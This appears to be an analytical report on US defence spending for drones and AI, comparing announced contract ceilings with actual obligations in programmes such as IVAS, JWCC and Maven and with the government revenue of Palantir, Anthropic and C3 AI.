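Several figures for the 2027 drone plans are close to $54 billion but cover different things. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. Adding $1 billion from the annual budget gives the $54.6 billion for DAWG that DefenseScoop (2026) found in the department's research budget. The $54.0 billion for autonomous systems excludes $14.4 billion of Drone Dominance money for counter-drone defense and includes the department's other drones and uncrewed vessels.

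The slides in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) list "over $74B" for drones and counter-drone technology. This total combines the $53.6 billion with $20.6 billion for other systems, so adding any of the smaller figures to it would count the same money twice.

Much of the Drone Dominance money has little to do with software.

| Part of the plan | Requested |
|---|---|
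| Buying drones and encouraging companies to make more | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying drones in combat zones | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| Training and personnel | $4.3 billion |

The software is 8% of the $54.6 billion total, so an article about $54.6 billion for "AI warfare" would mostly describe hardware, bases and logistics. The department also calls the plan a "multi-year investment", so even full funding would not mean $54.6 billion of spending in 2027. If the department committed the money evenly over three years (a hypothetical period), it would commit about $18 billion a year.

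### One-off reconciliation money

Most of the increase depends on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass certain tax and spending laws without the 60 votes the Senate usually needs. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) says the administration is using it to avoid having to offer Democrats more non-defence spending in return. Budget documents call this money "mandatory" and the annual money "discretionary", although no law requires Congress to provide the mandatory part of a request.

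| | Total | From reconciliation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department, 2026, enacted | $1,009.1 billion | $151.5 billion | 15% |
| Whole department, 2027, requested | $1,450.0 billion | $350.0 billion | 24% |
| Autonomous systems, 2027, requested | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion | 73% |
| AI and command and control, 2027, requested | $58.5 billion | At least $46.0 billion | At least 79% |
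| DAWG, 2027, requested | $54.6 billion | $53.6 billion | 98% |

The AI share is a minimum because the reconciliation request has another $2.9 billion for AI, some or all of which may be included in the $58.5 billion. If all of it is included, the annual budget contains $9.6 billion, three times the 2024 sum for the same two purposes.

The department's 2026 budget request relied on a reconciliation bill for $37.1 billion of its research money and $51.9 billion of its procurement money, about a fifth and a quarter of those budgets. Washington Technology's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (2025) warned that much drone spending would probably depend on the bill. Congress passed it in July 2025, with $153.3 billion for the department, which planned to use nearly all of that money in fiscal year 2026.

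The Senate committee found that almost a year after the law passed, agencies had obligated only 50% of the money, or about $77 billion if the rate applies to the full $153.3 billion. For 2026, the department asked for $961.6 billion and Congress provided $1,009.1 billion, but some of the extra money was still uncommitted more than eight months into the year. The committee cited the delay as an argument against reconciliation, but Hurst had described freedom over timing as one of its attractions, so the delay is weaker evidence of trouble than it looks. Because of such delays, an "enacted" figure may not match that year's spending.

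Money from the 2025 reconciliation law is harder to follow than regular appropriations. Appropriations laws normally come with tables that assign sums to budget lines. The Congressional Research Service notes that the reconciliation law had no such tables, and that it funded broad purposes as well as specific weapons.

The Senate committee points out that continuing resolutions, which are stopgap funding laws, don't extend reconciliation money, so a programme that relies on this one-off money can be left with nothing when it runs out. But the budget dispute doesn't affect money that an agency has already received. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Marcia Holmes, deputy director of the Golden Dome missile shield, said in November 2026 that the programme was progressing on reconciliation money already obligated.

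### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

Congress has not passed the $350 billion. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another defence reconciliation law. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. To pass a law with Republican votes alone, Congress would have to act in the few weeks before then, which looks very unlikely.

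The annual laws were late too. By September, Congress had not passed the authorization act (Congressional Research Service, 2026) or the defence appropriation, and a continuing resolution was in force in November. The committees' bills are the best available guide to what DAWG will receive.

| Outcome for fiscal year 2027 | Money for DAWG | Share of request |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the whole request | $54.6 billion | 100% |
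| Senate committee's bill | About $4 billion | 7% |
| House committee's bill | $1 billion | 2% |
| Continuing resolution all year, at the 2026 rate | About $0.2 billion | 0.4% |

The $1 billion comes from a bill summary by the House Appropriations Committee. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes an additional $3 billion, which the table assumes adds to the $1 billion requested in the annual budget. The Senate committee also spread its extra drone money across the military services, so some of it may not appear under DAWG's name. The figure in the last row could be too high if the group's 2026 money came from reconciliation, which a continuing resolution would not extend.

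A sensible forecast would start between $1 billion and $4 billion, a small fraction of the request but still four to 18 times what the group received in 2026. Calling the plan a failure because it lost over 90% of its money would be as misleading as reporting that the Pentagon is spending $54.6 billion on autonomous warfare.

AI infrastructure is likely to do worse. The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-off request into annual funding. Munitions, Golden Dome and the F-35 fighter account for about $56 billion of it. That leaves at most about $13 billion for everything else, compared with the $102.5 billion the department requested for drones and AI together.

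The department described its request as 44% more than in 2026, but without the one-off $350 billion the total would be 9% higher. The annual budget alone would grow by 28%, from $857.6 billion to $1.1 trillion, so a forecaster who expects no reconciliation law should still expect a large rise in ordinary defence funding.

### Whether the AI directives have money behind them

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order and a national security memorandum that told agencies to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that neither came with any money. The Defense Department buys most of its command software from operations accounts, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. The Navy was already cutting training and flight hours. On June 24 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion of emergency funding, including $67.1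 billion for defence, but the request had no line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and acknowledges the company's commercial interest.

The opposing view is that AI software can be funded without its own budget line. Lackey concedes that emergency requests rarely include items that narrow. Money that refills the operations accounts could pay for software as well as fuel, although commanders might spend it on fuel. The Palantir memo also shows that senior officials can tell their staff to find money for a particular supplier.

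The timing also weakens Lackey's case. The department sent Congress its 2027 request in April, two months before the directives, so the 2028 budget is the first regular one that could reflect them. The 2027 request already had at least $9.6 billion for AI and command and control in the annual budget, which doesn't depend on reconciliation.

Lackey is probably right that software budgets were tight in the summer of 2026, but a missing budget line is weak evidence that adoption slowed. Contract data can help settle the question, since defence obligations from July to September 2026 should all be public by the end of December. If obligations to the main AI software suppliers were well below those in the same months of 2025, the shortage of operations money probably delayed purchases.

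## Announced value against money spent in past defence technology programmes

Older programmes show how much of an announced sum the government later committed and what it received in return. In the contracts below, the share of the ceiling used ranges from 6% to 43%. The two lowest shares, 6% and 8%, are close, but the Army abandoned the headset bought under the first contract, while orders under the second, a cloud contract, rose more than fivefold in the next 15 months.

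| Programme | Ceiling | Date of figures | Share of term elapsed | Obligated or ordered | Share of ceiling used | What the military received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army headsets (IVAS) | $21.9 billion | April 2025 | 40% | $1.4 billion obligated | 6% | Nearly 10,000 headsets, now going into storage |
| Military cloud (JWCC) | $9 billion | June 2024 | 32% | Nearly $0.7 billion ordered | 8% | Cloud services from four companies |
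| Military cloud (JWCC) | $9 billion | September 2025 | 57% | Over $3.9 billion ordered | 43% | The same services, with much larger orders |
| Maven Smart System | $1.275 billion | September 2025 | About 27% | $293 million obligated | 23% | Targeting software in wide use |
| Army Vantage | $618.9 million | February 2026 | About 30% | $68.9 million, under another contract | Not meaningful | A data platform in use |
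| Background investigation system | No single ceiling | September 2024 | Five years past its deadline | $2.4 billion spent, including on older systems | None | An unfinished system |
| Replicator drones | None (a delivery target) | August 2025 | 100% | No contract total | None | Hundreds of drones, against a goal of several thousand |

### The Army's headsets

The Army wanted the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) to show soldiers maps, targets and thermal images in front of their eyes. Microsoft adapted it from HoloLens, its commercial augmented-reality headset, and won a production OTA in April 2021. The terms, published by Breaking Defense, set a ceiling of $21.88 billion over ten years. The Army could order headsets only in the first five years, and the five one-year options that followed covered logistics support. By April 2025, 40% of the full term had passed, but so had 80%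 of the ordering period.

The Army's acquisition chief did not expect to spend the full $21.9 billion allowed under the IVAS headset contract. Defense Daily's *Army Unlikely To Spend Full $22 Billion Under Current IVAS Production Deal* quotes Doug Bush, then new to the job, describing the ceiling as the cost "if we hypothetically got everything that was allowed". A later budget request shows how high the ceiling was. For fiscal year 2025, the Army asked for $255 million to buy 3,162 headsets, or about $81,000 each. At that price, $21.9 billion would buy about 270,000 headsets, although the ceiling also had to cover spares, engineering and support.

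The Army bought 5,000 IVAS headsets of the first version in 2022 and 5,000 of the second in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). The early versions reportedly gave soldiers headaches, eyestrain and nausea. They also added weight to the helmet and worked poorly in low light. Army Times (2026) quotes GAO's account of an Army evaluation in which soldiers found the headsets difficult to wear and no better than the equipment they already had.

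Microsoft then redesigned the display for a third version, IVAS 1.2, and narrowed its field of view from 70 to 60 degrees. GAO concluded that the new version had not adequately fixed the problems users reported, but an Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that low-light performance and reliability had improved enough and that the Army couldn't afford to produce the headset at scale. In April 2025 the Army cancelled the operational assessment that would have informed its production decision, and stopped testing and production, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Defense Department's operational testing office.

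The Army had already paid for its 10,000 headsets when it decided not to issue them. In 2022, the Defense Department's inspector general had warned that the Army had no suitable measure of whether soldiers would accept the headsets, and that it could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment they might not want to use. The auditors were right to doubt that soldiers would accept the headsets, but they treated the contract ceiling as the possible loss. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) estimates the whole programme's cost at $1.8 billion, or 8% of the ceiling.

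Three official figures for IVAS and Microsoft look inconsistent, but they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $1.4 billion | Money obligated through the 2021 production agreement by April 2025 |
| $1.7 billion | Money obligated to Microsoft through all its defence OTAs, fiscal years 2021 to 2024 |
| $1.8 billion | GAO's estimate for the whole IVAS programme |

The first two figures differ by at least $0.3 billion, and by more if the Army obligated some of the $1.4 billion after fiscal year 2024 ended. GAO does not itemise Microsoft's other agreements. Part of the difference could come from earlier prototype work on the headset, since fiscal year 2021 began six months before the Army signed the production agreement. The Congressional Research Service dates the $22 billion deal to 2018, which is probably when that prototype work began.

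HigherGov's copy of the federal record for the production agreement lists the whole $1.39 billion on the agreement itself, with no task orders, so a forecaster who added up only orders would find nothing. The record also lists Anduril as the supplier, because Microsoft transferred the agreement to Anduril in April 2025. A search by company could therefore credit Anduril with $1.39 billion, although the Army committed nearly all of it while Microsoft held the agreement.

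The ceiling in that record never fell, and in June 2025 it was $22.35 billion, 1% higher than at the start, although GAO reports that the Army had reduced the award's overall value. Officials did bring the end of the ordering period forward by almost six years, to May 2026. The end date can be more informative than the ceiling when a programme is in trouble.

The Army still wants a device of this kind and has since awarded $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up, to prototype a replacement over 18 months. Together these awards equal about a quarter of what the Army obligated for IVAS.

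### Cloud computing and a slow start

The US Department of Defense planned to buy up to $10 billion of cloud computing through the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. Eversden (2019) reported in *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon* that the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, had warned that further delays would harm troops. The department cancelled JEDI in 2021. The $10 billion figure was a poor forecast of spending, even though officials had considered the need urgent.

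The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies share one $9 billion ceiling over a three-year base period and two one-year options, according to Department of Defense contract documents (2024). The base period began on November 28, 2022, according to another of the department's contract documents (Department of Defense, 2024).

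Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program* reported that each of the four companies received an order worth up to $3.8 million in March 2023. Together the orders came to 0.2% of the ceiling, nearly four years after Deasy's warning about JEDI. By late June 2024 the total was nearly $700 million, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The department had then used 8% of the ceiling in 32% of the time, which was reasonable grounds for scepticism.

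Orders then grew faster, reaching $2.7 billion in 2025 (MeriTalk, 2025) and over $3.9 billion by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to Perez, a reporter for the same trade publication. By then, orders had reached 43% of the ceiling and 57% of the term had passed.

Projecting the average pace of orders since the start of the contract gives about $6.9 billion over five years. But the department placed about $3.2 billion of orders in the 15 months after June 2024, which raised the pace from $37 million a month to roughly $210 million. At the later pace, orders would reach the $9 billion ceiling around the end of September 2027, two months before the last option expires. A forecaster who extrapolated in June 2024 from the orders placed up to then would have predicted about $2.2 billion for the whole five years.

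These totals count orders, not payments. An order can have its own ceiling, and cloud customers typically pay for what they use. Govly's *Microsoft Delivery Order for Enhancing JWCC Cloud Capabilities* (2026) describes a one-year order with an award amount of $1.76 million and a ceiling of $6.04 million. The officials who gave the $3.9 billion total did not say whether they had added up award amounts or ceilings. If they added ceilings, and every order resembled this one, the department would have committed only about $1.1 billion. One small order is not enough evidence to correct the total, but it shows how far "total orders" could be from actual spending.

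Some of the growth is also spending that moved from elsewhere. In June 2026 the Navy's Neptune Cloud Management Office announced orders with all four companies, without giving their value. Each order consolidates the Navy's and Marine Corps' use of one provider, partly to obtain larger discounts. JWCC totals could rise as a result even if the Navy used no more cloud computing. The totals also do not measure AI spending alone, since the same services store files and run ordinary software.

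The department took up the first option, since AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) describes the contract as being in its fourth year and the base period lasted three. Edwards's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department asked companies to compete for a successor with a ceiling 2.4 times as high. Officials set that ceiling after several years of orders, so it deserves more weight than JEDI's. However, the department has only requested offers, and AFCEA's earlier report said that officials wanted the next version to include more providers and other capabilities, so part of the increase may reflect a wider range of products.

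### When the ceiling rises

The Maven Smart System is a well-known case of officials raising the ceiling on a military AI contract. In May 2024 the US Department of Defense gave Palantir a five-year indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract worth up to $480 million, after a successful prototype. A year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million to $1.275 billion and kept the end date of May 2029.

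DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reports two official explanations for the increase. A defence official said that combatant commands were using the software more and that the department had added capacity in response. An Army official said that the increase was for expected future demand and that "no acquisition decisions have been made". Both accounts can be true, because active users had more than doubled since January 2025, to over 20,000, but nobody had yet ordered the extra licences.

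The Maven record copied by HigherGov, which officials last changed in September 2025, shows $292.7 million obligated 16 months into the contract.

| Ceiling used for the calculation | Share used after 16 months |
|---|---|
| Original, $480 million | 61% |
| Raised, $1.275 billion | 23% |

Raising the ceiling lowered the share used while demand was growing. At the same average pace, obligations would reach about $1.1 billion after five years, more than twice the original ceiling and 86% of the new one. Officials were probably right to raise it, although 16 months into the contract they had not needed any of the extra $795 million. Unlike the IVAS ceiling, the raised Maven ceiling looks like a plausible forecast of spending.

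The page's automatic summary also lists $328.9 million as the amount that "has been obligated", but that is the current value of the orders. The department has not yet committed $36.2 million of that value.

The Maven contract omits some spending on Maven. In January 2026 an Army command bought Maven software under the Army's separate $10 billion agreement with Palantir. HigherGov (2026) lists that order at up to $3.2 million, of which the Army had obligated $1.1 million. The order is small, but a forecaster watching only the Maven contract would miss it and any larger ones that followed.

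The department has since made a longer commitment to Maven. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, meaning an approved programme with its own place in the department's budget, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The department had already been using the software in the war with Iran. Feinberg's order is better evidence than the contract's ceiling for predicting whether Maven will outlast the contract.

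Army Vantage, another Palantir product, combines the Army's data on readiness, logistics, recruiting and finance. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024) reported a follow-on deal worth $400.7 million over up to four years, with a ceiling of $618.9 million. Over the full four years, $400.7 million averages about $100 million a year.

About a year later, the Army bought Vantage through its $10 billion Palantir agreement instead. Voidly (2026), a site that republishes USAspending records, lists $68.9 million obligated for an order that runs to mid-December 2026. The Army may have placed other orders for Vantage, so this order alone doesn't prove that spending fell short of the average. But if all later orders go through the larger agreement, the Army will spend little of the ceiling on Vantage's own contract, even as staff continue to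 use the software every day.

Adding up obligations by company avoids this problem. Wakeman cites data from the research firm GovTribe showing $3.2 billion of obligations to Palantir since 2024, more than twice Maven's raised ceiling. That total includes work for civilian agencies, and a forecaster can't tell from it how much went to any one product.

### High spending with little to show for it

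A programme can disappoint even when spending is high. The department began developing its background investigation system in 2016 and planned to finish it in 2019. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, reports that the department spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the older ones it was supposed to replace from fiscal year 2017 to 2024. That is more than seven times the $324 million that the department had obligated through the production OTA by April 2025. A forecaster tracking only the OTA, one of the programme's most visible purchases, would have seen a small part of the cost.

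The delay increased spending, because the department had to keep the old systems running while it built the new one. The department paused development in 2024 and is now modernising the old systems instead of replacing them entirely. Officials expect to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027 and to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO now considers the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, so the spending forecast is more credible than the delivery date. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their move to continuous checks on staff with security clearances.

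In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled a new ground control system for GPS satellites that had taken more than 13 years, cost over $7 billion and never replaced the old system. GAO found that the department has an incentive to commit money quickly to avoid losing it to another programme. If a programme has used much of its ceiling, that may therefore show only that officials were good at committing money.

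The Navy's Constellation-class frigate shows that using a contract option isn't always a sign of satisfaction. The Navy used options worth more than $3.4 billion to order six ships before it had completed the design. In November 2025 it announced that it was stopping work on four of them. Nobody had sailed in these ships when the Navy used the options, and an option is good evidence of regular use only if people have already tried the product.

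### A promise measured in drones

Replicator had no contract ceiling. In August 2023 the US Department of Defense promised to field several thousand inexpensive autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months. DefenseScoop (2025), citing current and former officials, reported that the department had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* relies on a former official for the same conclusion. The exact number is classified.

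Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. If so, the programme could have looked successful in obligation data while falling well short in deliveries. Some of the shortfall may have been a delay, because factories need time to fill orders. A forecaster who wanted to know how many drones troops had in August 2025 would have done better to count deliveries than contracts.

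The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to its defenders, Replicator's more important purpose was to change how the department buys new technology. That may be true, but it would be hard to disprove, whereas the original promise had a number and a date. The goal was "multiple thousands" of drones, which means at least 2,000, so even 900 would have been less than half.

The Washington Times (2025) reported in a follow-up that Replicator had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office for which the department later requested $54.6 billion. Replicator's second phase, on defences against drones, went to the Army-led task force that placed the first order under the Anduril agreement. Both organisations have inherited programmes that had trouble delivering large quantities on time, so their quantity forecasts deserve some discount. The discount shouldn't be too large,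 because the thousands of drones on contract may have arrived in the year since.

### Four causes of the same low share

Most of a contract's ceiling can go unused because the product failed, orders came slowly, the ceiling was deliberately set high, or the work moved to another contract. Other records can help to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Example | Other signs in public records |
|---|---|---|
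| The product fails | IVAS | Officials shorten the ordering period, orders stop and a competition for a replacement begins |
| Orders start slowly | JWCC in 2024 | Orders grow each year and officials take up the first option |
| Officials leave room for possible demand | Maven | Orders continue while officials raise the ceiling |
| Orders move elsewhere | Vantage | The same product appears under another contract number |

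Spending can also fall short of the announced value for more than one reason. The $21.9 billion ceiling for IVAS was far above what the Army expected to spend, and then the product failed. Even if the headset had succeeded and the Army had spent half the ceiling, the ceiling would still have been a poor forecast.

One rough measure is the share of the ceiling used divided by the share of the term elapsed. A result of 1 means orders are on pace to use the entire ceiling. The result was about 0.2 for both IVAS in April 2025 and JWCC in June 2024. JWCC's rose to about 0.8 by September 2025. A single reading could not have distinguished the two programmes, but the trend in orders, together with evidence of whether people were using the product, probably could have.

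Well before the Army stopped buying IVAS, soldiers had reported physical problems and the inspector general had questioned whether they would accept the headset. JWCC's warning signs were administrative. Buying offices needed time to switch to the new contract, but the four companies were already selling commercial cloud services to other customers. Slow orders are less worrying when a product already works elsewhere than when its testers report headaches.

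The ordering pattern also depends on the product. Cloud use can grow gradually as offices move their software, so early orders are likely to be smaller than later ones. Hardware can arrive in large batches. The Army's purchases of 5,000 headsets a year might have looked steady in 2022 and 2023, but they fell to zero when it decided against full production.

### Why famous cases mislead

None of these ratios is a base rate for how much of its announced value a typical contract uses. Journalists and auditors write about contracts that are unusually large or have gone badly wrong. A very high ceiling often makes the share used low, and programmes that GAO selects as examples of waste can't show how common waste is.

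Suppose a department signs 100 technology contracts and ten of them fail. Reporters cover eight of the ten failures and five of the 90 other contracts. Someone who relied on this coverage would see eight failures among 13 contracts and estimate a failure rate of 62%, when the real rate is 10%.

Cases chosen to show growth have the opposite bias. Maven's $480 million contract followed a successful prototype, and the 2024 Vantage deal extended existing work. Programmes that failed earlier never received a large production ceiling, so comparing a new AI trial with Maven would make the trial look too promising. Using IVAS as the comparison for every military software purchase would make those purchases look too weak.

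The Brookings count of federal AI contracts has problems, but it was not built from famous cases. Agencies had obligated 74% of the potential value of the contracts in its oldest group, compared with 6% for IVAS. The count mixes ordinary contracts with contract vehicles, so the share for IDIQ contracts alone would be higher or lower than 74% by an unknown amount.

The averaging method also matters. In an invented group of ten contracts, nine each have a $10 million ceiling and $8 million obligated, and one has a $1 billion ceiling and $60 million obligated. The typical contract has used 80% of its ceiling, but the group as a whole has used 12%. The 80% is the better starting point for a small contract, and the 12% is better for predicting how much of a combined ceiling the government will spend. Neither would be a safe guide for another $1 billion contract, because the group contains only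 one.

A forecaster could build a more useful base rate from the federal contract database:

1. List every IDIQ contract for software or data services that the department signed in one past year, such as fiscal year 2018, whether or not it received press coverage.
2. Add up all obligations under each contract, including orders and deobligations, and compare them with both the original and the latest ceiling.
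3. Check whether the department bought the same product through another contract afterwards.
4. Report the results separately for large and small ceilings, and for contracts with a single company and those with many.

The list should include contracts that are still open. Leaving them out would remove many of the successes, because agencies tend to extend contracts for products that people use and let the others expire. For each open contract, the share used so far is a minimum for the final share. A forecaster should compare it with other contracts at the same point in their terms, because JWCC's share after 19 months was less than a fifth of its share after 34 months.

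## What companies report as government revenue

Publicly traded companies publish results every quarter, and a few report government sales separately. These figures are a useful check on contract data because different people compile them under different rules. Contracting officers enter a sum in the federal database when they sign or change a contract, while accountants record revenue as the company delivers the work, even if the customer paid months earlier. An outside auditor examines the annual accounts. Revenue also includes classified work and sales through resellers, which public databases often miss or list under another name.

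### From revenue to total contract value

Company results usually include larger sums that look more like contract ceilings than revenue. Suppose the invented agency's $5 million order for 2,000 accounts included four one-year renewal options at the same price, and the company delivers the service evenly over the year. After nine months, the order would produce four different figures.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented order |
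|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Work delivered so far | $3.75 million |
| Remaining performance obligations | Firmly contracted work still to deliver | $1.25 million at most |
| Remaining deal value | Work still to deliver, plus unused options | $21.25 million |
| Total contract value | The whole contract at signing, with every option | $25 million |

US accounting rules define the first two measures. Remaining performance obligations generally leave out work that the customer can cancel without a significant penalty. US agencies can usually cancel at their convenience, so the $1.25 million could shrink to almost nothing. Companies define the last two measures themselves, outside the audited accounts. In a 2021 press release, Palantir said that its deal value "presumes the exercise of all contract options and no termination of contracts", although customers could cancel most of its contracts.

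Palantir doesn't seem to count the full ceiling of a contract vehicle. The Army signed an agreement with the company for up to $10 billion in the summer of 2025. *Palantir Reports $1.18B Q3 Revenue, Guides $4.4B Full-Year* puts Palantir's new contracts for July to September of that year at $2.8 billion, and Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* puts the company's entire remaining deal value at $8.6 billion. Both totals are below $10 billion, so neither can include the full ceiling. Palantir's deal value is therefore a firmer figure than the ceilings in contract announcements.

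### Palantir's US government revenue

Palantir's revenue from the US government was $426 million in the second quarter of 2025. *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports $486 million for the third quarter of that year. In the third quarter of 2026 the figure was $953 million, 96% more than a year earlier. Growth had been 90% in the previous quarter (Fortune, 2026).

The table below compares the third quarters of the two years. The 2026 figures for future work come from 金融界's Chinese-language account of the company's earnings call, *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

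| Palantir | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, all customers | $1.18 billion | $2.31 billion | 96% |
| Revenue, US government | $486 million | $953 million | 96% |
| Total value of new contracts | $2.8 billion | $2.9 billion | 6% |
| Remaining deal value | $8.6 billion | $13.4 billion | 55% |
| Remaining performance obligations | $2.6 billion | $4.9 billion | 88% |

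These accounts help settle whether the Army's agreement brought new spending or only combined existing spending. Palantir's US government revenue nearly doubled over the following year, and merging contracts can't double what a company earns from the same work. Cutting out resellers would explain only a small part of the increase. Most of it must be additional spending on Palantir, though some of that money may previously have gone to other software companies.

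Revenue also exceeds what the public contract records would suggest. GovTribe data cited by Wakeman in August 2026 showed $3.2 billion of obligations to Palantir since 2024. If revenue rose every quarter, Palantir earned between $2.7 billion and $3.3 billion from the US government in the five quarters to June 2026. Adding its government revenue from 2024 and early 2025 would almost certainly take the total well past $3.2 billion. Classified contracts, sales through other companies, the 90-day delay on defence data and pre-2024 obligations that paid for later work could all contribute to the gap.

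Palantir's latest quarterly revenue from the federal government, multiplied by four, is $3.8 billion a year. Using a keyword search, Brookings researchers found about $2.9 billion a year of federal obligations under new AI contracts with all suppliers. The periods differ, and some of Palantir's government work isn't AI, but the search must be missing a lot if its total for all suppliers is smaller than one supplier's revenue.

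Contract announcements were a poor guide to the size of this growth. Spread evenly over ten years, the Army's ceiling comes to $250 million a quarter. Palantir's quarterly revenue from the US government rose by $467 million in one year, so a forecaster who took the ceiling as the most optimistic case would have underestimated the growth. Other announcements in the period included a $448 million Navy contract for shipbuilding software and the $795 million increase in Maven's ceiling. Palantir doesn't publish its revenue by contract, so outsiders can't work out how much of the growth came from any one contract.

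The "Funding Palantir" memo allowed up to $243.9 million through March 2027, about a tenth of what Palantir would earn from the US government over the same months at its latest reported rate.

### Why revenue grew 96% and new contracts 6%

In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier, while the value of its new contracts hardly grew. Much of the difference arose because new contract value had already jumped 151% in the third quarter of 2025, which made further growth hard to achieve. The slowdown alone therefore doesn't show that demand had peaked. Over two years the gap is much smaller, with new contract value up about 2.7-fold and revenue up about 3.2-fold.

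Contract length can also make new contract value and annual revenue move in opposite directions. Suppose a customer replaces an expiring three-year, $30 million contract with a one-year, $15 million contract. The company reports half as much new contract value, although it will earn 50% more per year. Something similar may be happening in government sales. When an agency replaces a long contract with a contract vehicle and then orders a year at a time, the company's new contract value can fall while the agency uses the software as much as before.

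The growth rates cover the whole company, so on their own they are a poor measure of government demand. New US commercial contracts came to $1.46 billion, up 11%. Subtracting them from the total leaves about $1.46 billion for all governments and for companies abroad, almost the same as a year earlier. This suggests that new government contracts were roughly flat while revenue from governments grew 81%, which is a reason to expect government revenue growth to slow eventually. One quarter is weak evidence, though, because a single large order can move the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

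Remaining deal value is a better sign of how long the growth can last. In 2025 it equalled about 1.8 years of revenue at that quarter's pace, and in 2026 about 1.4 years. Palantir is still signing more work than it delivers ($2.9 billion against $2.3 billion), so its remaining deal value is growing, but more slowly than its revenue. Unless signings pick up, revenue can't keep doubling every year.

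In 2025 Palantir attributed the 88% growth in its remaining performance obligations mainly to commercial contracts. The figure includes very little government work that an agency can cancel, so the increase is weak evidence of growth in government sales, and government revenue could fall by half with little change in this measure beforehand.

For the next few months, the company's own forecast is probably the best guide, since its executives can see orders that the public can't. They have reason to forecast cautiously, because investors punish companies that fall short. Palantir told investors to expect at most $2.164 billion in revenue for the third quarter and took in 7% more. It forecast about $2.65 billion for the fourth quarter. That figure covers all customers, so a forecaster has to estimate the government's share.

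### Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the public, a US company must publish a prospectus that describes its business and its risks. Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. Government contracts account for less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026).

That share could still be a large sum. One percent of every $10 billion in annual revenue is $100 million, or 50 times the $2 million that federal records list for Anthropic's 2025 defence award. The prospectus figure is an upper limit, so the true amount could be much lower, but the limit allows for a good deal of government business beyond the best-known award.

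Government staff can also use Anthropic's models when their agency has no contract with the company. Figma, a design software company, built AI features on Anthropic's Claude for products that it sells to federal agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma warned investors that the Pentagon's ban could hurt those sales. Anthropic probably counts its income from Figma as commercial, in which case the share of under 1% leaves out some government use.

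Anthropic warned that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from President Trump's order that agencies stop using its models and from the Pentagon's supply chain risk label. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) adds that the company worried about its reputation with commercial customers. Anthropic also cited a regulatory action. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case against the Pentagon's label, which it lost in September.

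The effect on military use seems to have been much larger than the effect on Anthropic's direct sales. By mid-June the Department of Defense said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). The department had an interest in making the switch sound easy, and it is unclear how it counted workflows. If the claim is roughly right, Anthropic's models had been handling a large part of the department's AI work even though the company earned under 1% of its revenue from governments. The move is better evidence about suppliers than about adoption, because staff who switched to another company's model were still using AI.

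### A ceiling larger than the company

Raising a contract's ceiling can do little for a supplier's reported revenue. In May 2025 C3 AI, a much smaller listed software company, announced that the US Air Force had raised the ceiling on its contract for software that predicts when aircraft need repairs, from $100 million to $450 million. The new ceiling exceeded C3 AI's revenue from all customers in the year to April 2025, which was about $389 million. In the quarter of the announcement, its total revenue fell to about $70 million, from $87 million a year earlier.

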